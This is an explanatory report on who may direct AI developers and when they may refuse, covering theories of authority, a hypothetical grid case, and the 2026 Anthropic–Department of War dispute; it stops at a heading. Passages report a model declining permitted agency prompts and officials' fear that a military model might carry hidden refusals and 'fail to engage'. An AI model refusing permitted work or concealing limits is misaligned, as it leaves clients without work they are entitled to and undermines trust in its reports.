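# Who may direct the developers of safety-relevant AI systems, and when they may refuse

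## Clients, developers and engineers, and what gives one the right to direct another

Private companies design most of the powerful artificial intelligence systems now in use and sell or license them to hospitals, banks, software firms and governments. These clients often want a say in what a system will do. They may ask for a capability that the company would rather leave out, or want to remove a safeguard that gets in the way of their work. Deciding who should prevail draws on contract law, public law, engineers' professional ethics and the old question in political philosophy of what gives one party the right to direct another. The matter became a public argument in 2026, when the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025) designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to authorise two uses of its models.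 The dispute was still before the courts in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In this report, a *developer* is the company that designs and trains an AI system. A *client* commissions, buys or licenses the system and wants to direct its design or use. A *contractor* has agreed by contract to supply work or a product to a client; developers are often contractors, either directly or through an intermediary company. An *engineer* is an individual who builds or tests the system. The report treats engineers and their employers as separate parties because either may object to work that the other is willing to do. A system is *safety-relevant* if a fault in it, or a harmful use of it, could seriously injure people or violate their rights.

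### From training to use

A developer first trains a model by adjusting a very large mathematical system on a huge collection of text and other data until it can produce similar material. Further training, which researchers call alignment, makes the model follow instructions more reliably and decline some of them. The developer decides almost everything at this stage, but an important client may get a model of its own. US national security agencies, for example, use Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models dedicated to them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

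More than one party next tests the model for safety. The developer looks for conditions under which the model gives dangerous or false answers. In the arrangement the California court described, cloud firms and the Department of War then ran their own security tests and evaluations before the department approved each new model. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines for the model and with human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised this work; it only responded to the department's feedback and requests. Either side could therefore in effect block a model, the developer by declining to release it and the client by declining to accept it.

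Somebody then adapts the general model to a purpose. In an example from *AI Supply Chains* (2025), one organisation trains a language model and another, which makes a healthcare app, fine-tunes it, that is, trains it a little further for its own product. Legal duties can move along with the work. Under the European Union's AI Act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its "provider", which is the Act's word for the developer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point to an awkward fact about these intermediate firms: they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they tailor the model to the settings where harm actually occurs. (Reed and colleagues call such a firm a "deployer". The Act gives that name to the organisation that uses the system, so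 the same word can mean different parties in different texts.)

Developers often deliver a model through a cloud firm, which hosts it on its computers, or through a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with a government and buys components from others. The developer may then have no direct contract with the final client for that use. The companies in between have to pass on the developer's *usage policy*, the contract terms that list the uses it forbids. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a related problem that Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues named the "accountability horizon", in which each party can see little of the chain beyond those it has contracts with.

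Once the client's staff start work, the developer's remaining control depends on how it supplied the model. On Anthropic's commercial service, safeguards can detect activity that the company considers harmful and sometimes interrupt it. Monitoring in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot change the model's behaviour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter a delivered model or shut it down. To change the model, the company has to replace it with a newly trained one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), however, a federal appeals court in Washington thought that training the model and being able in theory to push updates were enough to show that Anthropic had influence.

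Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in such a chain has a complete picture. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how clients will use it, while the client knows its own work but may never have heard of those weaknesses. The chain ends with "recipients", people who experience the effects of the system's actions but had no part in producing them. An individual engineer has less control than the word "developer" might suggest. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* also covers work by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who showed that guidelines for responsible AI often assume a centralised control that does not match engineers' actual roles.

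### Three kinds of direction

Directing a system's *design* means deciding how it behaves, including what data the developer trains it on, which requests it declines, and which safeguards run alongside it. Directing its *permitted uses* means deciding what kinds of work a client may use it for, which the parties usually fix in a contract. Directing a *particular operation* means making one decision at one time, such as whether to use the system tonight to help plan a raid, or tomorrow to read a certain patient's scan.

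A party can hold one of these without the others. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic model decides which patients to examine with it but has almost no say over how it is trained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this separation in February 2026 when defending limits on categories of use. He wrote that the Department of War makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to particular operations. But a limit on use can also give the developer a say over particular operations. If a contract forbids a use but lets the developer grant exceptions one at a time, the client may have to ask permission in the middle of an operation.

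Developers also direct their clients when they write usage policies. They need a justification for doing so, just as clients need one for the demands they make of developers.

### Refusals by companies, engineers and models

A company refuses by declining a contract or a term in it. Its managers can explain the decision, bargain over it and reverse it.

When an engineer refuses a task her employer has assigned, perhaps citing a professional code of ethics that puts public safety first, she acts for herself, and her employer may disagree. Employees can also take a position apart from their company without refusing work. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", according to the docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces.

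A model "refuses" only in a looser sense. It produces a message declining the request because its training has made that response likely. This learned tendency is called *trained refusal*, and developers publish documents about when it should happen. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the model should obey users and the client firms that build on it, except in categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor client firms can override. Anthropic's comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, uses the word "principals" for the parties Claude is meant to help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its service and the end users. The constitution asks Claude to decline openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and never to present deliberately poor work as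 its best; Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may decline harmful requests even from Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*.

A model may be trained to refuse requests that the contract permits. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. The California court attributed the refusals to the choice of model and saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence. Anthropic and its partners worked to adjust the model to the agency's needs. A contract can also forbid something the model would do if asked. The usage policy for Claude Gov is such a limit, because Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it. Claude's constitution does not fill this gap either. *Corporations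 Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the constitution does not govern military deployments.

### What makes authority legitimate

A large client can often make a developer comply by threatening to take its money elsewhere, but this power does not settle whether the developer ought to comply. Philosophers call a state a *de facto* authority if people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule. A *legitimate* authority has a right to direct others, and they have reason to respect that right.

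The usual mark of legitimate authority is that its directives give people a reason to act because of their source, whatever their content. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose account dominates the modern discussion, added that a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than just being weighed against them. How many it replaces depends on the authority's scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a workplace manager, whose instruction may override an employee's view that another method is more efficient without overriding her objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Much of the argument about AI developers concerns where that boundary lies.

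In commerce, the right to direct someone usually rests on their consent. A developer who signs a contract or an engineer who accepts a job takes on duties, much as a person does by promising, but those duties extend only as far as the agreement. John Locke, who based political authority on consent, thought that even consent could not empower a ruler to destroy or enslave his subjects. The philosopher A. John Simmons counts silence as consent only if everyone understands it that way, the means of consenting are clear and easy, and dissent does not carry severe consequences. David Hume had earlier mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in their country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who obeys the captain because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea.

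Hume's point is not decisive, since people do bind themselves under pressure, as when they buy health insurance because they fear illness. These writers were thinking of states, but a developer with one dominant client, or an engineer who cannot afford to lose her job, faces a similar difficulty. A contract also binds only those who make it, and the recipients at the end of the chain have not agreed to anything.

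**Democratic authorisation.** An elected government can claim authority over people who never signed an agreement with it. The argument is that citizens have to live under common rules but disagree about what these should be, so the proper way to decide is a vote that treats everyone's interests and opinions fairly. A person who defies the result claims more say than her fellow citizens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, this authority belongs primarily to the elected assembly, and the executive has authority as an instrument for carrying out the assembly's decisions. This matters when the client is a government department, because a demand in a contract negotiation is not a statute. Most theorists of this school also deny that the assembly's authority extends to laws that undermine the basic equality of citizens.

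Seth Lazar applies the democratic idea to AI in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He argues that the right people must exercise power, however well others might exercise it, and that the few employees of private businesses who design influential algorithms lack the authority to shape so much of people's shared life. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that a system can behave well even if nobody had the right to set its objectives. Both arguments count against developers who in effect make rules for the public. They have less force against a developer that merely declines to supply something, because it claims much less authority.

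A person may also have reason to follow someone who is more likely to get things right. This is the basis of Raz's answer to the problem of "subjecting one's will to that of another", as he described it in *The Problem of Authority*. His "normal justification" test, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asks whether "the alleged subject is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating an authority's directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly.

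Suppose a walker wants to cross a tidal bay, and a local guide knows where the quicksand is and when the tide comes in. She is more likely to arrive alive if she stops whenever he tells her to than if she judges the sand for herself. On Raz's test, the guide therefore has authority over her during the crossing. His orders must be based on reasons she already has, such as avoiding drowning, so he cannot send her on a longer route for his own enjoyment. She should follow those orders in place of her own judgment about the sand, rather than weigh the two together. His authority is also piecemeal, so it does not cover what she does on the far shore or bind a second guide who knows the bay equally well.

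Raz's test has attracted strong objections. Stephen Darwall imagined a client who would do better by following every instruction from her financial adviser. She may be foolish to ignore the advice, but she does not owe the adviser obedience. Raz could reply that his theory makes an exception when it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Thomas Christiano offers a harder case, in which George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows that he will run it badly. He serves his own reasons best by doing the job they give him, so the test seems to grant the Nazis authority over him, which few people would accept. Nathan Adams proposes repairing the test by also requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to acknowledge the responsibility that comes with issuing directives.

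*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) recounts what David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the general mistake of thinking that knowing more is enough to make someone the boss. When a developer warns that its model is unreliable at some task, a client has a strong reason to *believe* the warning. Showing that the client must therefore *do* as the developer says takes a further argument.

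Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and it is also hard to meet in practice in an AI supply chain. A client who cannot inspect the training has trouble checking the developer's claim to know better, and a developer who cannot see a classified operation has trouble checking the client's.

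These grounds can favour different parties because they depend on different facts. Suppose a government department wants to use a model for a task that the developer's usage policy forbids. Consent favours the developer if the department accepted the policy, but it favours the department if the developer signed a contract allowing any lawful use. Democratic authorisation favours the legislature, and the department as far as it acts within the powers the legislature gave it. Who has better judgement depends on the subject. The developer probably knows more about whether the model is reliable, and the department about what the operation needs, while the engineer who ran the relevant test may be the best judge of some narrow point. Giving better judgement priority over the other grounds would not settle the dispute either. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*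 that Raz's test fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate, and on the democratic view a citizen who knows better than the majority is still bound by its vote.

### A request to remove a limit

In a hypothetical case, a public agency that runs a country's electricity grid licenses a model through a prime contractor. The model carries out routine switching by itself, with one limit built in by the developer. If a step would cut power to more than 5,000 homes, the system stops and waits for a human operator.

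After a winter of storms, the agency asks the developer to remove the limit. Its operators say that the wait has twice let a local fault spread. No law forbids the change. The contract obliges the developer to make reasonable modifications on request, but the developer's usage policy prohibits unsupervised control of critical infrastructure. The developer's managers hesitate. They have tested the system mostly with the limit in place, but the agency is their largest customer.

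One engineer tells her manager that she will not work on the change. She ran two hundred storm simulations with the limit off, and in three of them the model misread a failing sensor and blacked out a district with a hospital in it. Her manager answers that human operators also make mistakes in storms, and that nobody has counted those. The agency has not seen her results, which the company treats as confidential, and she has never been inside the agency's control room.

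## How Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over two limits on use

Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over a request much like the grid agency's, except that the limits were in a contract rather than in the software. The two sides agree on most of the facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in August 2026 after both had submitted evidence. They still contradict each other on two points, both about how far Anthropic wanted to involve itself in military operations.

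### Before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, according to Open's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment*, Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and with Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments and armed forces. The Department of War used Claude through partners' platforms, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work.

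In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies. Anthropic had trained it to work with classified material, which the commercial models may decline to handle. Its usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. But the policy had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit later said the second could involve Claude identifying a military target, determining that it met the criteria for attack, and launching the strike, all independently.

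These limits caused no visible trouble for about a year. After 18 months of vetting, the department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling that year, according to El Espectador's *"Terminator" o te terminamos*. In August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of that government. Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that, as far as it knew, the department had not objected to the two limits when it took up Claude Gov. The California court found that the department had identified no supply chain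 risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The department changed its position in the autumn of 2025 (Anthropic dates the change to September), during negotiations over GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives the department's staff access to AI models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and sign an *"all lawful uses" clause*, which lets the client use a system for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. This clause would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors.

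Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations for the department. Amodei defended the two limits on somewhat different grounds. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The company's lawyers later said that such a mistake could kill American service members or civilians.

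He had a similar worry about surveillance, that the model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. This second argument bears directly on the clause the department wanted, because if the law has a gap, a promise to stay within the law does not close it.

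In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason in evidence to the California court, saying that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move Claude off its systems if it preferred another supplier.

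Meanwhile, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had made the clause general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian the Pentagon Anthropic Ruling*, a forum post, quotes two more passages, in which he called for models "free from usage policy constraints" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

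The memorandum came months after the department first made its demand of Anthropic and about six weeks before the ultimatum, so the clause was not devised to penalize one company. The memorandum probably left Michael less room to compromise, because any exception for Anthropic would depart from the secretary's written order.

On 12 January, Hegseth gave a speech announcing GenAI.mil, which offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for unclassified work. He said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, took this as a dig at Anthropic. Amodei also argued his side in public, publishing a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies and discussing the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. In their emails both men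 complained about the press coverage. Michael later cited Anthropic's part in it as a reason for treating the company as a threat.

### What an executive asked about Venezuela

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Officials who monitored the raid had Claude on their screens, running inside Palantir's software. Albergotti doubted that Claude played a meaningful part. People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up only 10 to 20 per cent of a custom Palantir application.

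Accounts of what happened next differ. A senior defence official told Albergotti that someone from Anthropic had discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at a regular check-in between the companies. According to the official, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved. The executive was alarmed that Anthropic might resist the use of Claude in a military operation, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false. Its spokesman said the company had raised no concerns with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

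Michael gave the department's version in a court declaration of 17 March, stating that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of using the technology in the operation. The California court could not tell from the department's file whether the executive had doubted that Claude was up to the task, thought the operation wrong or illegal, or had something else in mind. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection.

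The D.C. Circuit described the episode differently, as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in the operation. That does not fit easily with Michael's memo of 2 March, in which he called the use "clearly permitted" by the prime contractor's existing terms. Perhaps Anthropic raised a doubt that the department thought baseless. The public evidence shows little more than that the subject came up and that a Palantir executive heard an objection.

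The Palantir conversation could have done damage even if it was a misunderstanding. Military planners told Albergotti that they feared building on a product like Palantir's and discovering during an operation that a supplier's terms forbade its use. Several of his sources traced the break to that conversation. The department had asked for the clause months earlier, so the conversation cannot have started the dispute, but it probably turned an argument over contract language into one about whether the department could trust its supplier.

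### Whether Anthropic wanted an approval role

Michael also wrote in the memo that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained what he meant in another declaration, on 24 March. He said that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the two limits.

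Anthropic denies asking for such a role. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes a sentence the company offered for the contract, acknowledging that the licence gave it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy, and treated the remark about phone calls as an offer to allow exceptions.

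Both sides may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic would have seen agreeing to consider exceptions as softening a prohibition, because it would otherwise have refused every such request. The department could have read the same words as requiring it to ask a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's disclaimer would not have settled the matter either. A commander who may not use a tool for some purpose is constrained whether the supplier decides during the operation or decided a year earlier, even if only the first arrangement involves the supplier in the operation.

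### The ultimatum of 24 February

By mid-February, officials were talking openly about punishing Anthropic. One told Albergotti that the military had begun to see the company's models as a possible "supply chain risk". A *supply chain risk designation* is a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier from certain government systems. The same official spoke vaguely of barring subcontractors such as Palantir from using Claude.

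On 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. The government has not disputed Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. According to Heck, he said nothing to suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had tampered with it.

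He ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the department might compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. That would treat Claude as essential to defence, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

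Amodei answered in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the department should make military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### From the deadline to the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on his social media site that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Department of War and others to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He warned that if it did not help during the phase-out, he would use the full power of his office against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

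A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. But he also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

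Civilian agencies began to comply that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration withdrew Anthropic's models from its own AI service. Officials at the State Department told colleagues to cancel everything with the company. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. Its models, like those of Google and xAI, were already available on GenAI.mil. Amodei told his staff in a message that the protections OpenAI claimed to have secured were "safety theater". The message leaked on 4 March, after the department had made its decision, but the government's lawyers later cited it as evidence of hostility.

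In a four-page memo of 2 March, written after the announcement, Michael argued that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat. He wrote that Anthropic had first insisted on terms stricter than the law and then asked for an approval role, that it had used the press against the department during private talks, and that its leadership had questioned an operation while US forces were in action. He also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, though he identified no technical means of doing so.

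Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, allows the department to exclude a supplier from its national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. It covers a wider range of information technology, and a finding under it can lead to exclusion across the federal government. The agency must normally give a company notice and 30 days to reply before making such a finding. Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent national security needs, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The determinations were narrower than his post. They kept Anthropic's products out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it, but did not stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

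Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here." The California court found the email hard to reconcile with his memo of two days before, and it does suggest that the department's chief negotiator still thought a deal was possible, but none followed. Within days the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the department cancelled the $200 million agreement. Two courts later disagreed about the designations. A district judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the one under Section 4713 a month later.

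## The view that an elected government decides, within the law

Supporters of the Department of War could argue that Anthropic was the wrong party to rule out mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, without defending either. When Hegseth announced the designation, he demanded access to Claude "for every LAWFUL purpose in defense of the Republic", in a post that The Mary Sue reproduced. According to Compact, he said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should determine how the military conducts itself.

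The argument would cover any purchase by an elected government, military or not:

1. The law leaves public agencies many choices about how to use a tool, and somebody has to make them.
2. Officials answer to voters and courts for these choices. A supplier's executives do not.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes one of these choices in the officials' place.
4. People who run dangerous operations need to know in advance what their tools will do.

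Therefore a government client may direct the use of what it buys, and only the law limits it.

### Vetoes and reliability

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, wants decisions about military uses of AI to stay "in the hands of the people", according to an interview that Fortune (2026) reported. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes a post in which he also gives a practical reason, which is that a limit that looks simple, such as "defensive uses only", is hard to apply. If a navy parks a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards it as a threat, it is unclear whether a system that protects those ships is defensive. A supplier that wrote the limit into the contract has a say in the answer, even if it never wanted to approve operations. Luckey's point is a better reason for calling a limit a veto than the department's disputed account of its meetings with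 Anthropic, because his point does not depend on what the supplier intended.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists at least a dozen for Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, granted that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but thought it could not expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He also agreed with the California judge that an appeal to national security cannot end judicial review. His colleague O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected to leaving operational control with "a private permission structure".

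The government worries about reliability because it depends on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Emil Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how much they needed Anthropic and that they might lose access. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May 2026 that the software might also contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". The court's majority accepted this concern. As MeriTalk reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

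A hidden refusal is dangerous in a weapon, but a commander can plan around a limit that both sides have written down, as he plans around the range of an aircraft. Permitting a use also does not make a model reliable at it. If Claude often misidentifies targets, as Amodei feared, a contract that lets it select them gives the commander a worse tool. The need for reliability is therefore a good reason to demand full disclosure of a model's limits and plenty of warning before a supplier withdraws, but a weaker reason to demand that there be no limits.

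### Why being right may not be enough

Even if Amodei was right about both uses, someone who believes in the authority of elected government can still say that the decision was not his. Thomas Christiano, the philosopher who imagined George in the Nazi factory, developed a theory that explains why, most fully in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

Christiano adds a reason why a fair vote should bind people who disagree with the outcome. Justice requires shared institutions to treat everyone's interests as equally important, and to do so in a way that people can see for themselves. But people's judgment is fallible and tends to favour the interests and experiences they know best, so they will disagree about which results are good. An equal vote can therefore assure everyone that they count as equals in a way that good results cannot. Someone who overrides the vote asks the others to trust,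 without reason, that her judgment is free of this bias.

On this theory, a developer's expertise does not entitle it to overrule the public, even when the developer is correct. The podcast host Robert Wiblin resists this, because he thinks one can favour elected control as a general rule, see that it would lead to serious harm in a particular case, and weigh the two against each other. Christiano could accept this weighing when someone is deciding what to argue or how to vote, but he would object if they used it to justify defying a decision that binds them.

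But Anthropic may not have been bound by any democratic decision. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, objected that Congress had played no part in the affair. He noted that Congress has not approved even the name "Department of War", and that only Congress can change the department's legal name. The blog Birchtree claimed that Congress had passed no laws on military uses of AI, so the department was making its own demands rather than carrying out a statute.

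A defender can answer that Congress created the department, funds it, and leaves many decisions to it, and that nobody expects a separate statute for each battle plan. This is a good answer about operations, but it is less convincing about contract terms, where the department is a buyer and the seller has not yet agreed to anything. Under Christiano's theory, it is wrong to defy the law, but no law required Anthropic to sell Claude without its limits. Congress could pass one, and it has already given the executive some power to compel suppliers through the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use. If the government validly ordered a developer to supply a model under that act, the developer would find it much harder to claim a right to refuse.

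So the democratic argument supports a government that makes "all lawful uses" a condition of buying, but it does not show that a developer acts wrongly by rejecting the condition and losing the sale. A brief that the Society for the Rule of Law excerpted argues similarly, from Anthropic's side, that the company may configure its products as it sees fit and the department may refuse them.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, is often grouped with Luckey, and he asks what standard there could be other than laws passed by an elected Congress. But he calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal". In January 2026 Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have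 every incentive to destroy it. Unless Anthropic accepts a subservient position as AI approaches that level of power, he argued, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson may well be right about how states behave, but that concerns *de facto* authority. A company can have strong reasons to fear a government that has no right to command it. His premise has some moral weight when restated as the claim that the more dangerous a technology is, the less comfortable anyone should be with private control of it. The America First Policy Institute took a similar line in November 2026, when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported that the institute cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI. These warnings are a good reason for public control, though a legislature could exercise that control over the department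 as well as the developer.

### Why OpenAI accepted the clause

OpenAI signed a contract that allows the Department of War to use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) justifies this partly on the grounds that AI companies and the democratic process have to work together closely. The company also thought that the US military needed strong models because its potential adversaries were adopting AI, and it wanted to ease tensions between the department and the AI companies. It asked the department to offer the same terms to OpenAI's competitors and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

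Besides relying on the law, OpenAI named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It argued that the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so a clause limiting use to lawful purposes excluded it. As further protection, OpenAI offered the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety software, and arranged for OpenAI staff with security clearances to take part. In its view, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract did not cover.

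Critics were unconvinced, and The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" left a lot of leeway. On 2 March, two days after publishing its explanation, OpenAI announced additional contract language that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

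These terms are hard to reconcile with the principle that only the law may limit a government client. Amodei had said that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If he was right, the department accepted a limit stricter than the law. However, the new passage begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so it is hard to judge how far the limit extends. OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safety software. A company that runs such software while its model is in use may have more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

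Defenders of the department can fairly say that officials freely agreed to OpenAI's terms, so nobody took a public decision away from them. But the department had also worked under Anthropic's limits for about a year. If consent is decisive, the department could still ask for new terms, though it could not describe every limit on a lawful use as a usurpation.

### Aircraft makers do not choose targets

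AI developers can be compared to weapons makers like Luckey's company. A company that builds a bomber does not choose what the air force bombs. It may know the aircraft better than any pilot, but it has not seen the intelligence or weighed one target against another, and it is not accountable for the war. The company also knew what a bomber was for when it took the order. Luckey applies this view to his own business, saying that the US government decides whom he may sell to.

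The comparison holds for particular operations, and Amodei accepted this when he wrote that the department makes military decisions. It also has some force against a company that trains a special model for classified military work, since such a company should expect soldiers to use it.

This view is less helpful for deciding which kinds of work a developer must support. Suppose an aircraft maker sells the air force a transport plane but declines to fit bomb racks. Nobody would accuse it of vetoing the air force's bombing campaign. It has chosen what to make, and the air force can buy a bomber from someone else. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily limit its uses by choosing what to build, because the same model that summarises maintenance reports can also compile a file on a citizen or rank possible targets. The developer has to restrict uses in the contract or try to train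 the model to refuse them.

The air force owns the transport plane, so it could still bolt racks onto it after delivery, though that might void the warranty. This favours the government's side of the comparison, because a buyer normally expects to control its property. But developers usually license their models rather than sell them, and often keep supplying new versions. The client has bought a continuing service on stated terms, which is closer to hiring the maker's crew along with the plane.

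The two cases also differ in who selects the targets. The aircraft maker can leave that choice to the customer because an officer makes it. In the autonomous use that Anthropic prohibited, Claude might make it. The developer's training would then help determine whom the weapon hit, so the developer could not plausibly say that it had left the choice to the air force. The public would also have little reason to welcome the arrangement, because a private company's training decisions would shape the use of lethal force. That is an argument for putting public officials in charge of how such a system behaves, but it could equally be an argument for having an officer continue to select the targets.

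### The client decides what is lawful

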